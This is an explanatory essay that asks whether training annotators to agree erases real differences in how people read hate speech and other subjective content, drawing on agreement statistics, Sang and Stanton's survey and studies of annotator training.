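# Does training annotators to agree erase real differences in how people read subjective content?

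## What do annotators do, and how is their disagreement measured?

Annotators, called raters or coders in some fields, attach labels to items such as social media posts, images or chatbot replies, usually to train or test a machine learning model. Many labels record something plain, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Others record whether a post is hateful, a remark toxic or a chatbot's reply unsafe, and here competent, attentive people often give different answers that they can each defend. Material of this kind is called subjective content.

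Projects that label subjective content tend to treat disagreement as a fault and train annotators to reduce it. Some disagreement does come from annotation errors, which are labels given for an invalid reason, such as tiredness or a misunderstood instruction. But annotators may also disagree because they have different readings of a post, meaning considered and stable interpretations. Training could in principle remove either kind of disagreement, and the figures that projects usually publish do not separate the two.

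### What the labels are for

Social media companies use labels to build and test moderation classifiers, models that decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes billions of user-made and AI-generated items to check, while labels are sparse and experts are expensive. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*, a trade-press account of Meta research, reports that policy staff first label several hundred examples, and expert reviewers then train for about two months to reach working standard. According to the article, getting from the first examples to several thousand expert labels takes months more and raises the cost of labelling about tenfold.

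Labels also serve as a standard for judging other labellers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set that in-house specialists label and adjudicate. The company scores both its human reviewers and its language models against this set.

Chatbot developers need labels for safety training and for testing. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators reviewed 27,819 requests and candidate answers and decided whether a model that handles both images and text should allow each one, warn, send it for review or refuse. Those labels went into both the model's training set and its test set. In other projects, people grade the filters that screen a chatbot's conversations or rate how natural its replies sound to a native speaker.

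Language models now do much of this labelling. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) calls them "instant annotators" that sort thousands of posts in minutes. People still tend to set the standard. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful passages in the reasoning that models write before they answer, eight people labelled 691 sentences, and a Claude model then labelled the full dataset with examples from that human set in its prompt. In this way, habits shared by a few trained people can affect the labels across a whole dataset.

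### One comment on its way to a label

Procedures differ between projects, but *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow a single item through it. The researchers collected about 200,000 Bangla comments posted on Facebook and YouTube during the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, to label each one positive, neutral or negative. A hate speech project goes through much the same stages, although sentiment is a milder question than hate.

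Suppose a comment praises the police so warmly that it might be mockery. The researchers mask any links and user names, keep the emojis, and attach the news post the comment replies to. Two of fourteen annotators, all native speakers who know the events, then label the comment independently. They follow guidelines, which are written rules and examples that show which label an item should get. These guidelines count sarcasm as negative, but the annotators still have to judge whether the comment is sarcastic.

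If the two labels match, as they did for 78.4% of the comments, the shared label stands. Otherwise a senior validator decides, with a panel of three for the hardest cases. The result is the gold label, which the project treats as correct. For comments that reached a validator, Alim and colleagues also keep the two original labels, so later researchers can see what the overruled annotator answered.

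Many projects settle disagreements by vote instead. Reducing several labels to one is called aggregation. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed how it was done in 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers where aggregation applied, about a third reported majority voting and 14% reported that someone had chosen the label for each item. Klie and colleagues could not determine the method in 46%.

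As a last check, two validators who had taken no part in settling disputes relabelled 2,000 of the Bangla comments without seeing the gold labels, and their labels matched the gold labels 94.2% of the time. This is good evidence that another senior person using the same guidelines would choose the same label, but weaker evidence about whether the overruled annotators misread the comment or had a fair case. Items on which two annotators agree may also be adjudicated. In *Guarding with Judgment*, 4,032 items went to adjudication because the annotators disagreed, and another 932 did because a separate model's assessment differed from the label both annotators had chosen.

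### How projects train annotators

Annotator training is instruction, practice and feedback meant to make annotators apply the guidelines in the same way. It involves more than handing someone the guidelines, and it is separate from choosing whom to hire, although projects often do all three and report them in one paragraph. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation that Klie and colleagues examined mentioned training, though some of the others may have trained annotators without mentioning it.

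Where papers do describe training, it usually starts with the guidelines. In crowdsourced work these may fit on the annotation screen, while a set of Facebook moderators' guidelines leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. A trainer may go through the guidelines with annotators. For *MENLO* (2025), which collected ratings of chatbot replies in 47 languages, the researchers held live sessions with their expert annotators and recorded the sessions for later reference. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) paid eight volunteers in Myanmar and gave them a 90-minute video session in Burmese with a specialist in the country's politics.

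Annotators next practice on a few examples and compare their answers with gold labels that the researchers or other experts have already set. This practice can be brief. Annotators for *ESC-Skills* (2026), a study of chatbots that offer emotional support, worked through five items with reference scores. Annotators for *MENLO* had to reach 80% accuracy against the researchers' own answers, and those who fell short went back for retraining.

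Feedback can come from a supervisor or from other annotators. In the Myanmar project, two people labelled the same batch separately, then discussed the posts they had labelled differently on a call with the trainer. Projects differ on how such a discussion should end. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which labels unsafe reasoning in models that handle images, three experts labelled 50 samples and discussed every ambiguous case until they reached consensus. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules, takes nearly the opposite approach. In its guidance, the purpose of calibration is "not to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases", and annotators learn when to mark a case as underdetermined. Both projects would describe what they did as calibration, so a reader can learn little from the word alone about what happened to minority readings.

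Candidates then often take a qualifying test. Alim and colleagues admitted only annotators who reached a kappa of at least 0.65 (kappa is an agreement score, explained below), and all fourteen did, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot safety filters, candidates studied the list of harm categories, did trial annotations and took an exam before any of their labels counted. A test with no teaching before it selects annotators rather than training them. For *HarmThoughts*, for example, eight of twelve candidates were hired because they scored above 60%. Selection can also raise agreement without changing anyone's mind, because it leaves out people who see things differently.

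Checks continue during the main annotation work. Alim and colleagues inserted hidden items with known answers at a rate of 2%. Annotators whose agreement fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain on the type of case they had trouble with, and qualify again, and the team reviewed the affected batches. *ESC-Skills* instead repeated 5% of its items and excluded annotators whose two scores differed by two or more points on over a fifth of the repeats. Hidden gold items test whether an annotator matches the project's answers, while repeated items test self-agreement, meaning whether an annotator gives the same item the same label twice. An annotator who reads subjective content in an unusual but consistent way will therefore pass the repeat check but can fail the gold check.

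### Two kinds of annotation

Whether an unusual reading should fail depends on what the labels are meant to record. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named two options in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one stated standard, whatever their own view. In descriptive annotation, they report their own view, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. An experiment comparing the two asked the descriptive group "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and the prescriptive group "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A platform enforcing a policy will want prescriptive labels, and a researcher studying how people perceive hate will want descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues add that many datasets come from projects that never chose between the two, so their labels neither survey opinion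 nor follow a rule. The choice also changes what disagreement means. Under a prescriptive scheme, it points to a misapplied or inadequate guideline. Under a descriptive scheme, it may be a finding about how people's views differ, though carelessness can also produce it.

A prescriptive scheme can become too detailed for annotators to apply. Drawing on their work at Cisco, Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that definitions detailed enough to settle the real boundary cases are too long for a human annotator to hold in working memory.

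### Counting agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is percentage agreement:

agreement = items with matching labels / all items

Its weakness is that people who label carelessly also agree some of the time. If two annotators each call 20% of posts hateful, and hand out that label at random, they will still coincide on 68% of posts: both say hateful on 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both say not hateful on 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts this expected agreement and asks how much of the remaining room the annotators have filled:

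kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means the annotators agree perfectly, 0 means they agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative score means they agree less often than that.

To see what training does to these numbers, suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts before and after training. Each annotator is the one who says "hateful" in half of their disagreements.

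| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both label the post hateful | 10 | 18 |
| Both label the post not hateful | 70 | 78 |
| They split | 20 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, before training and (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.875, afterwards. The annotators now agree on sixteen posts that they had split on, labeling eight as hateful and eight as not hateful. One annotator may have overlooked the rule that an attack on a nationality counts as hate, and now applies it. Or one may still consider a certain joke hateful but have learned that it doesn't count as hate under the project's rules. The table would be identical in both cases, so neither kappa score can show whether training corrected mistakes or overrode views on those sixteen posts.

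The formula is also useful for checking published figures. In the finished Bangla dataset, 47.6% of comments are negative, 31.5% positive and 21.0% neutral. Annotators who used the labels in those proportions would agree on about 37% of comments by chance, so the reported raw agreement of 78.4% would give a kappa of about 0.66. Alim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73, so their raw agreement and kappa probably do not describe the same set of labels.

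Two annotators are often too few for subjective content. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups. For each post, it calculates the share of all annotator pairs that agree (if four out of five annotators say "hateful", six pairs out of ten agree). It then averages this share over all posts and corrects for chance using the overall share of each label. It needs the same number of labels on every post. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when some annotators skipped some posts, and on a graded scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. With two annotators and a fair number of posts, alpha is very close to Cohen's kappa. In the example above, alpha is 0.378 before training.

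### When one label is rare

Hateful posts are usually a small minority, which distorts both kinds of score. Nkemelu and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which one post in a batch of 100 is hateful. One annotator finds it, and the other labels all 100 as not hateful. They agree on 99% of the posts, but because one of them never used the "hateful" label, the agreement expected by chance is also 99%. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99), which is 0, even though the annotators differed on only one post, through either a difference of opinion or a mistake.

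Partly for this reason, the researchers tracked their own annotators by percentage agreement, which rose from an average of 68.75% in the first batch to 93% in the fourth. That measure errs in the other direction, overstating agreement when one label is rare. Between those batches, the annotators' use of the "hateful" label fell from 286 of 800 labels to 43 of 800, although the researchers had shuffled the posts. At the later rate, annotators who labelled at random would agree about 90% of the time. A rough calculation from the paper's counts puts kappa at about 0.24 in the first batch and about 0.3 in the fourth, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. The annotators may well have been right to use the label less, since the guidelines confined hate speech to attacks on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, but the percentages can't show whether they were.

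*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among agreement measures, lists Gwet's AC1 among the alternatives. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is more stable when one label dominates, but few papers use it.

### How much agreement is enough?

In 1977 the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Klaus Krippendorff, for whom alpha is named, was stricter. He accepted labels as reliable from 0.8 and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. He later called 0.8 the bare minimum and recommended 0.9. The Bangla project's alpha of 0.71 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's earlier standard. Klie and colleagues, who collected these customary cut-offs,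 regard them as arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, and note that a sensible threshold may depend on how difficult and subjective the task is.

Even an agreement score above every threshold shows only that annotators are consistent. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, and Tian and colleagues plan for the case in which Pinterest's reviewers agree with one another but are all wrong about the policy. When kappa is low, Pinterest concludes that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed, and begins a review. This is reasonable for a platform that enforces its own rules, but it leaves out the possibility that the reviewers understood the policy and read the post differently.

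## Where does the claim of a trade-off come from, and does its source show it?

In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) investigated why people disagree about hate speech. They concluded that training may well raise agreement, but "at the expense of meaningful differences in how different people interpret" what they read. They present this as a key implication of their results, yet nobody in their survey received any training. The claim therefore depends on a theory of reading they borrowed from communication research, and on whatever support such a survey can add.

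### Manifest, pattern and projective content

The theory comes from a 1999 essay by Potter and Levine‐Donnerstein on content analysis, a method in which researchers sort messages into categories and count them. The essay separates manifest content, which is on the surface of a message, from latent content, which readers have to infer. It then divides latent content into pattern and projective content. Three invented posts show the differences among the three kinds.

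"Send the refugees home" contains the word "refugees". The word's presence is manifest content, and an annotator who denies it has made a mistake. *Methodological Issues in the Content Analysis of Computer Conference Transcripts* (Rourke, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of counting how often students address each other by name, and notes that a machine could in theory do this.

"Only eleven months to fix one street light. What a triumph for the council. Slow clap." This is pattern content because the annotator has to notice several cues that together signal sarcasm. An annotator who misses the pattern would probably accept the correction once someone pointed out the cues.

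The post "You hardly hear English on our street any more" is an example of projective content. Readers can't tell from the words alone whether it is hostile to immigrants, so they have to draw on their own mental schemas, meaning the experience and expectations they use to make sense of new things. One annotator may recognise a familiar opening to abuse, while another imagines a lonely neighbour. Both may have read the post carefully and understood the question.

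Sang and Stanton class hate speech as projective content. They argue that because schemas vary with age and personality, annotators will agree strongly only if they are very similar. But deciding whether a post is hateful often involves all three kinds of content. An annotator may have to check whether the post names a group, whether it is sarcastic, and whether it demeans anyone. Training could raise agreement substantially by teaching people to spot sarcasm, without changing any projective judgments. How much training erases differences in how people read posts depends on how much of the original disagreement was projective, and the theory doesn't include an estimate of that.

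Sang and Stanton regard agreement on projective content as a possible sign of loss. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein drew a different lesson from their own distinction and regarded such agreement as something a researcher should demonstrate. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, quote them as writing that coders' reliance on their own schemas "only increases the importance" of showing that the coders share their judgments. If several coders arrive at the same meaning, readers of the research will probably recognise it too. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein also argued that coding need not follow standards set by experts, so they weren't asking experts to impose a reading.

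A closer precursor of the trade-off claim is Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 remark, quoted by Rourke and colleagues, that "reliability often gets in the way of validity". The steps that make coders agree can also make their answers less valid. Rourke and colleagues describe a case in which one coder admitted that the other's conflicting answers could be correct, because some remarks fitted either of two categories. They gave the conventional advice that a research team that finds this much subjectivity should refine its definitions or its coding procedure.

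*Content Analysis* (White and Marsh, 2006) describes a quantitative tradition that seeks replicable coding and a qualitative tradition that looks for multiple interpretations from different readers. Researchers in the qualitative tradition would keep both answers when two readers disagree. The worry about forced agreement is about four decades older than Sang and Stanton's paper, which applied it to annotator training for machine learning and offered data.

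### How the survey worked

Sang and Stanton wanted to break the question "is this hateful?" into smaller judgments. They collected 98 definitions of hate speech from academic papers, laws and online platforms. In October 2020 they interviewed seven researchers who had experienced online hate speech or worked on it. They then put the themes on cards, and ten hate speech researchers sorted the cards into their own categories. Sang and Stanton used these categories to derive eight facets of hate speech: the speaker, the target, the content, the context, the impact, the intention, the language style, and a catch-all for other cues.

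They developed survey statements for only three of these facets (content, target and impact). They left out context and intention, although readers of an ambiguous post might well differ most on those. The ten experts wrote and checked 39 candidate statements, including "This post encourages violence" and "This writer probably fears women."

The survey used one hateful post and one neutral post from a popular social media platform. Respondents rated posts against the statements in two rounds, one of 50 people and one of 120. Most of them were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each survey took less than ten minutes. Respondents also gave their age group and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire covering extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

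Sang and Stanton then used factor analysis, a method that groups statements people tend to answer alike, on the assumption that one underlying judgment (a factor) explains each group. They settled on five factors, which together accounted for a little under half of the variation in the answers:

- violence
- fear of particular groups
- groundless accusation
- moral violation
- a mixture of harmful impact, insult and slander

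They then removed poorly fitting statements until 13 were left and the model fitted well by the usual standards. Three of the correlations between factors were above 0.75, which would normally raise doubts about whether respondents were making separate judgments. Sang and Stanton considered it too early to merge factors based on two posts. This is fair, because a hateful post is likely to score high on every factor and a neutral one low, even among people who distinguish the factors clearly.

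### Do the groups read the posts differently?

To compare age and personality groups, Sang and Stanton tested measurement invariance, meaning whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. In a factor model, a respondent's answer to each statement has three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying judgment + residual

For "This post encourages violence", the underlying judgment is how violent the respondent finds the post overall. The loading is how much the answer changes as that judgment gets stronger, the intercept is the answer's starting level, and the residual is the part of the answer the model doesn't explain. Researchers first fit a model in which both groups share only the same basic structure. They then make more parts equal, one step at a time, and check after each step whether the model fits significantly worse. A low p-value means the worsening is unlikely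 to be due to chance, so the groups probably differ in the part just made equal.

| Level of invariance | What must be the same in both groups | p-value: age, all five factors | p-value: conscientiousness, violence factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which factor | starting point | starting point |
| Weak | Also the loadings: a stronger judgment moves each answer equally far | 0.36 | 0.69 |
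| Strong | Also the intercepts: people with the same judgment give the same answer on average | 0.82 | 0.047 |
| Strict | Also the residual variances: answers scatter equally widely around the model's prediction | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

For age, the test rejected only equal residual variances. Suppose four younger and four older people find a post equally violent overall, and rate one statement about it from 1 to 5. The younger people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the older people answer 2, 4, 5 and 5. Both groups average 4, but the older group's answers are more scattered. The test detected this sort of difference, though Sang and Stanton don't say which group's answers were more scattered.

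Haste or a confusingly worded statement can cause scatter in the ratings as easily as individual interpretation can. The survey had no second round of ratings, which would have helped to separate these causes because people are more likely to repeat a considered answer than a careless one. The result does not show that older and younger people read the posts differently.

Even the difference in scatter is less secure than its tiny p-value suggests. Sang and Stanton also report the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. The model with everything equal across the age groups has the lowest BIC, 6203.1, compared with 6225.9 for the model that lets the scatter differ. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a related score with a lighter penalty, favours letting the scatter differ.

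The survey also doesn't show that the age groups read alike. Of the 170 respondents, 143 were aged 18 to 33, so the older group had at most 27 people. A real difference in loadings or intercepts could easily go undetected in a group that small. Comparing the two groups' average judgments would have been more direct, and could have shown, for instance, whether older people found the hateful post more violent. The models allowed those averages to differ, but Sang and Stanton report no comparison of them, or of the groups' final labels (hateful or not hateful), which are what a dataset would normally record.

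In their discussion, they correctly concede that the patterns "do not directly tell us how their beliefs about hate speech may differ". But in the next paragraph they write that older respondents express different beliefs about posts that advocate violence or make groundless accusations, a claim the statistics don't support.

The personality comparisons split respondents at the median score for each trait, which gives more balanced groups. Here too, forcing the scatter to be equal made the full model fit significantly worse. On individual factors, high and low scorers differed as follows:

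- extraversion: fear and groundless accusation
- agreeableness: fear and groundless accusation
- conscientiousness: fear and violence
- neuroticism: fear and violence
- openness: violence

Sang and Stanton give the full sequence of tests for only one of these nine results, conscientiousness and violence (last column of the table). The intercept test in that sequence gave a p-value of 0.047, the only reported sign that groups differed in more than scatter. A more and a less conscientious person who found a post equally violent may therefore have answered particular statements about it differently.

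This would be closer to a difference in interpretation, but it is only just significant at the conventional 0.05 level. Five traits and five factors make 25 possible comparisons, and if the researchers had run the intercept test on all of them, they could expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. They mention no correction for this. Again, the model with different intercepts has the better AIC, while the model with everything equal has the better BIC. An unequal intercept could also mean that the groups understood the wording of a statement differently, rather than the post.

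Sang and Stanton acknowledge that their scale was new and they used the minimum number of posts. They call for tests on more varied content, with several evaluations of each post, to separate differences between people from other sources of variation. They don't list the lopsided age groups or the lack of training among the study's limits.

### What would have to be true

The absence of training matters most for the trade-off claim. Respondents received no guidelines, practice items or feedback, and they did not relabel anything, so the survey cannot measure whether training increases agreement or what is lost when it does. The closest evidence concerns guidelines rather than training. Ross and colleagues, whom Sang and Stanton cite, found that annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their own opinions partly towards it but still agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.29.

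What remains is an argument, and a reasonable one. If people judge hate speech through schemas that differ, then training that makes them agree may do so by overriding some of those schemas. For the argument to establish a harmful trade-off, three premises have to hold, and any of them could be true while another is false:

1. Training raises agreement.
2. Part of what training removes is readings, and not only annotation errors.
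3. The loss matters for what people will use the labels for.

Sang and Stanton assume that training can raise agreement, which is the easiest premise to test and has the most evidence behind it. Researchers can compare trained and untrained annotators, or the same annotators before and after training, on comparable posts. Sang and Stanton suspect that training has limits, concluding that efforts to make dissimilar annotators consistent "may never fully succeed". But the trade-off requires training to work at least partly, because training that had no effect on people's labels would not remove any readings either.

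It is much harder to show that training removes real differences in reading, and the direct evidence is thinner. Other studies that Sang and Stanton cite give better grounds than their own survey for thinking that people read content differently before training. Roussos and Dovidio, for example, found that people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were more inclined to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech, and less inclined to see it as a hate crime. But most of the disagreement that training removes could still be error. To find out, a researcher would need to know why annotators chose their original labels and whether they would have stood by them.

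*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of how people learn to recognise attempts at social influence, has a design better suited to this question. The researchers compared annotators' free-text answers at two points in time, recorded whether each person's perspective had narrowed, broadened, changed form or stayed the same, and conducted in-depth interviews. They could therefore observe a perspective narrowing, whereas Sang and Stanton had one round of ratings and could only infer that training would narrow it.

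Whether the loss matters depends on the purpose of the labels. Sang and Stanton envision a moderation system that adapts to different communities. They suggest training it on the spread of people's ratings and the demographic traits associated with that spread, as well as on the averages. If annotator training removes a reading, such a system is missing data. Under a prescriptive scheme, the same loss may be welcome. For example, someone may excuse racist abuse because of a settled prejudice of the kind Roussos and Dovidio measured. That reading is stable rather than a mistake, but a moderation team has good reason not to let it decide the label.

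## How far does training raise agreement?

Trained annotators usually agree more than untrained ones, but nobody has cleanly measured how much more for hateful or toxic content. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned annotators of subjective content to training or no training. Projects that report agreement before and after training have often revised their guidelines or changed the task in between. The best pooled evidence comes from a neighbouring field, linguistic annotation.

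### Trained and untrained annotators in linguistics

In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, Bayerl and Paul (2011) pooled 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies. Annotators decided which sense of a word a sentence used (word-sense disambiguation), marked stress and intonation in speech (prosodic transcription), or wrote down the sounds of speech (phonetic transcription). On average, trained annotators agreed on 81% of items and untrained annotators on 70%.

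Bayerl and Paul also classified training as intensive or light. Training was intensive if it lasted two days or more, or if it was described with a phrase such as "extensive hands-on training". It was light if it lasted a day or less, or was only a short introduction.

| | Intensive training | Light training | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 86% (28 figures) | 75% (40 figures) | 70% (32 figures) |
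| Phonetic transcription | 78% (16) | 67% (24) | 26% (3) |
| Prosodic transcription | 93% (11) | 83% (13) | 83% (10) |

The counts for each task follow from percentages that Bayerl and Paul give. Some cells contain very little data. The 26% for untrained phonetic transcribers rests on three figures, and all 28 figures for intensive training come from only five studies. In prosodic transcription, light training did no better than none. For word-sense disambiguation, the differences were not significant, but only four of the 23 figures came from trained annotators.

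The larger problem is that this comparison is between studies, and nobody assigned the annotators to training at random. Projects that train people also differ in other ways from projects that don't. Studies exploring how well humans can agree often used untrained annotators and averaged 74% agreement, while projects that needed labels for automatic systems averaged 86%. Bayerl and Paul note that researchers generally consider agreement below 80% too low for that purpose and so won't report it. A team may also keep training its annotators until they reach 80% and then publish that figure. In both cases, the trained annotators look better partly because of what the team was willing to publish.

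The mix of tasks matters less. Of the 120 figures for trained annotators, 76 come from prosodic transcription, where agreement is generally high, while 19 of the 32 figures for untrained annotators come from word-sense disambiguation, where it is lower. If training had no effect and every group's agreement matched the average for its task, this mix would produce a gap of about two percentage points, compared with the eleven that Bayerl and Paul found.

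We still shouldn't expect training to raise agreement on hate speech by eleven points. A trainer can replay a recording to convince an annotator that they misheard a stress, but it is harder to convince them that they misread an ambiguous joke about immigrants. The figures are also raw percentages, which, unlike kappa, don't correct for chance agreement. With four equally common labels, a rise from 70% to 81% takes kappa from 0.60 to 0.75. With two labels and a fifth of posts hateful, the same rise takes kappa from 0.06 to 0.41.

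### What guidelines do without training

Röttger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on hate speech, but they varied the guidelines, not the training. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| What the annotators received | Average percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question asking for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
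| A question about whether the post met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The annotators given the short definition knew that they were supposed to apply criteria, yet they agreed no better than people who gave their own opinion. The gain in agreement therefore came from the detail in the guidelines. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, so Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views.

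The two columns of scores imply that chance agreement was about 67% among people who gave their own view and about 71% among those with detailed guidelines. The two groups must therefore have used the labels in fairly similar proportions. This means the difference in agreement also doesn't come from one label falling out of use, which inflated the percentages in the Myanmar project.

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) had already tested a short definition, with disappointing results, in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. They collected German tweets about the refugee crisis, put 20 of them into two online surveys, and randomly assigned 56 people to one survey or the other. One survey showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other showed no definition. Participants judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it,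 and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

The definition did affect answers to the ban question. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, against 17.6% in the other group, and they answered the hate speech question and the ban question differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these people had partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. But Twitter's definition lists things that users may not do, so a simpler explanation may be that participants answered "ban" to say that a tweet broke the rules, rather than to give their own opinion.

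Agreement stayed very low, with alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Yet the two groups judged the tweets similarly overall. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech in one group correlated strongly with the share in the other (0.895, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The disagreement was between individuals within each group. Even the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, reached an alpha of only 0.38 when pairs of them labelled all 541 tweets.

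Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions, and the later experiment supports that conclusion. However, the two studies used different posts, and the choice of posts greatly affects agreement. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators can reach very high agreement with minimal guidelines when a dataset is made up of clear hate and clear non-hate.

When a project gives annotators detailed guidelines and trains them in the same week, researchers can't tell which of the two increased agreement. On the 200 tweets, guidelines alone raised kappa to 0.78, so training could have added at most 0.22. But Röttger and colleagues expect annotators to need extra training when guidelines are long or complex. A moderator may be unable to use a 300-page rulebook without being taught how, and in that case any gain would come from both the rulebook and the training.

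### Before and after, in labelling projects

Several projects on harmful or otherwise subjective content report agreement at two points in time, including the Myanmar project of Nkemelu and colleagues. For *Abusive Span Detection for Vietnamese Narrative Texts*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2023) trained three annotators to mark passages describing abuse in personal stories from a newspaper. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted what people said in supportive conversations into nine categories, by psychological defence mechanism. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people who had passed a qualification stage labelled hate speech on German-language TikTok. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* compares people's labels before and after a long stretch of annotation work, so it measures the effect of practice more than training.

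| Project | Measure | Earlier | Later | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nkemelu and colleagues | Percentage agreement | 68.75% | 93% | The "hateful" label became rare |
| Nguyen and colleagues | F-score (overlap between marked passages) | 76.09% | 80.12% | The earlier figure already follows some training |
| *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* | Kappa | 0.426 | 0.667 | The team revised the guidelines between rounds |
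| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Alpha | 0.49 | 0.43 | Six people labelled each pilot item, three each main item |
| *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, experts | Alpha | 0.383 | 0.405 | Practice, with no untrained group beside it |
| *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, non-experts | Alpha | 0.290 | 0.286 | The same |

Changes in agreement range from a large rise to a slight fall, and the large changes need the most caution. The defence mechanism project trained its annotators in four rounds of ten conversations each, and met after every round to discuss disagreements and update the guidelines. The kappa of 0.426 comes from the second round, when agreement had dipped after the team introduced a simplified procedure. Part of the later rise may therefore be a recovery from that dip, and part may come from better guidelines.

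In Myanmar, almost all the change came by the second day. After a single round of calls with their partners and the trainer, annotators had cut their use of the "hateful" label to 48 in 800, close to its final level. In one pair given the same 100 posts, one partner had labelled 59 as hateful and the other only 13, so they can't have agreed on more than 54. In the next batch, they labelled three and two as hateful. The feedback clearly changed how these annotators used the label, but with the label now so rare, the estimated gain in kappa was only about 0.06.

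The smaller changes may be closer to what a project should expect when the guidelines stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues gained four points on 50 texts by retraining annotators who had already practised. All the texts contained abuse, so the score measures how well annotators located and classified it, not whether they agreed it was present. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, people kept getting faster, but agreement hardly changed. Each annotator's earlier and later labels also agreed only moderately, with an average alpha of 0.442.

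Training can also leave much disagreement in place. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), a dataset of toxic language, six students from different backgrounds went through three rounds of training. Their alpha for toxicity was 0.56 afterward, and the paper gives no figure from before the training. Earlier toxicity datasets that it lists reached 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64, so this well-trained group's agreement was in the usual range. The TikTok annotators agreed on over 90% of items about clear-cut topics, but on only 56–69% of items about contested ones. They had less trouble deciding what a post referred to than judging the attitude it expressed, and differences in reading would be most likely to show in judgments of attitude.

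None of these projects included an untrained group for comparison, and agreement can rise between two rounds for reasons unrelated to training. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), for example, two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their second scores correlated at 0.678. That was much higher than the correlation between their first scores, and higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. But the 250 texts included a group on which the original scores had been more than 50 points apart. Gaps that wide are often partly due to a slip or a passing mood, so they tend to shrink on a second attempt, an effect called regression to the mean. A project that retrains its annotators on the posts they disagreed about, and then measures agreement on those same posts, will attribute some of this shrinkage to training.

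### Steady annotators with different thresholds

Annotators may each apply a rule consistently and still disagree because one needs less evidence than another. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that agreement fell after a new annotator joined two who had worked on earlier rounds. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement between the newcomer and each of them was close to chance, with AC1 scores of 0.08 and 0.11. With only one newcomer, it is impossible to tell whether inexperience or a personal threshold caused the difference.

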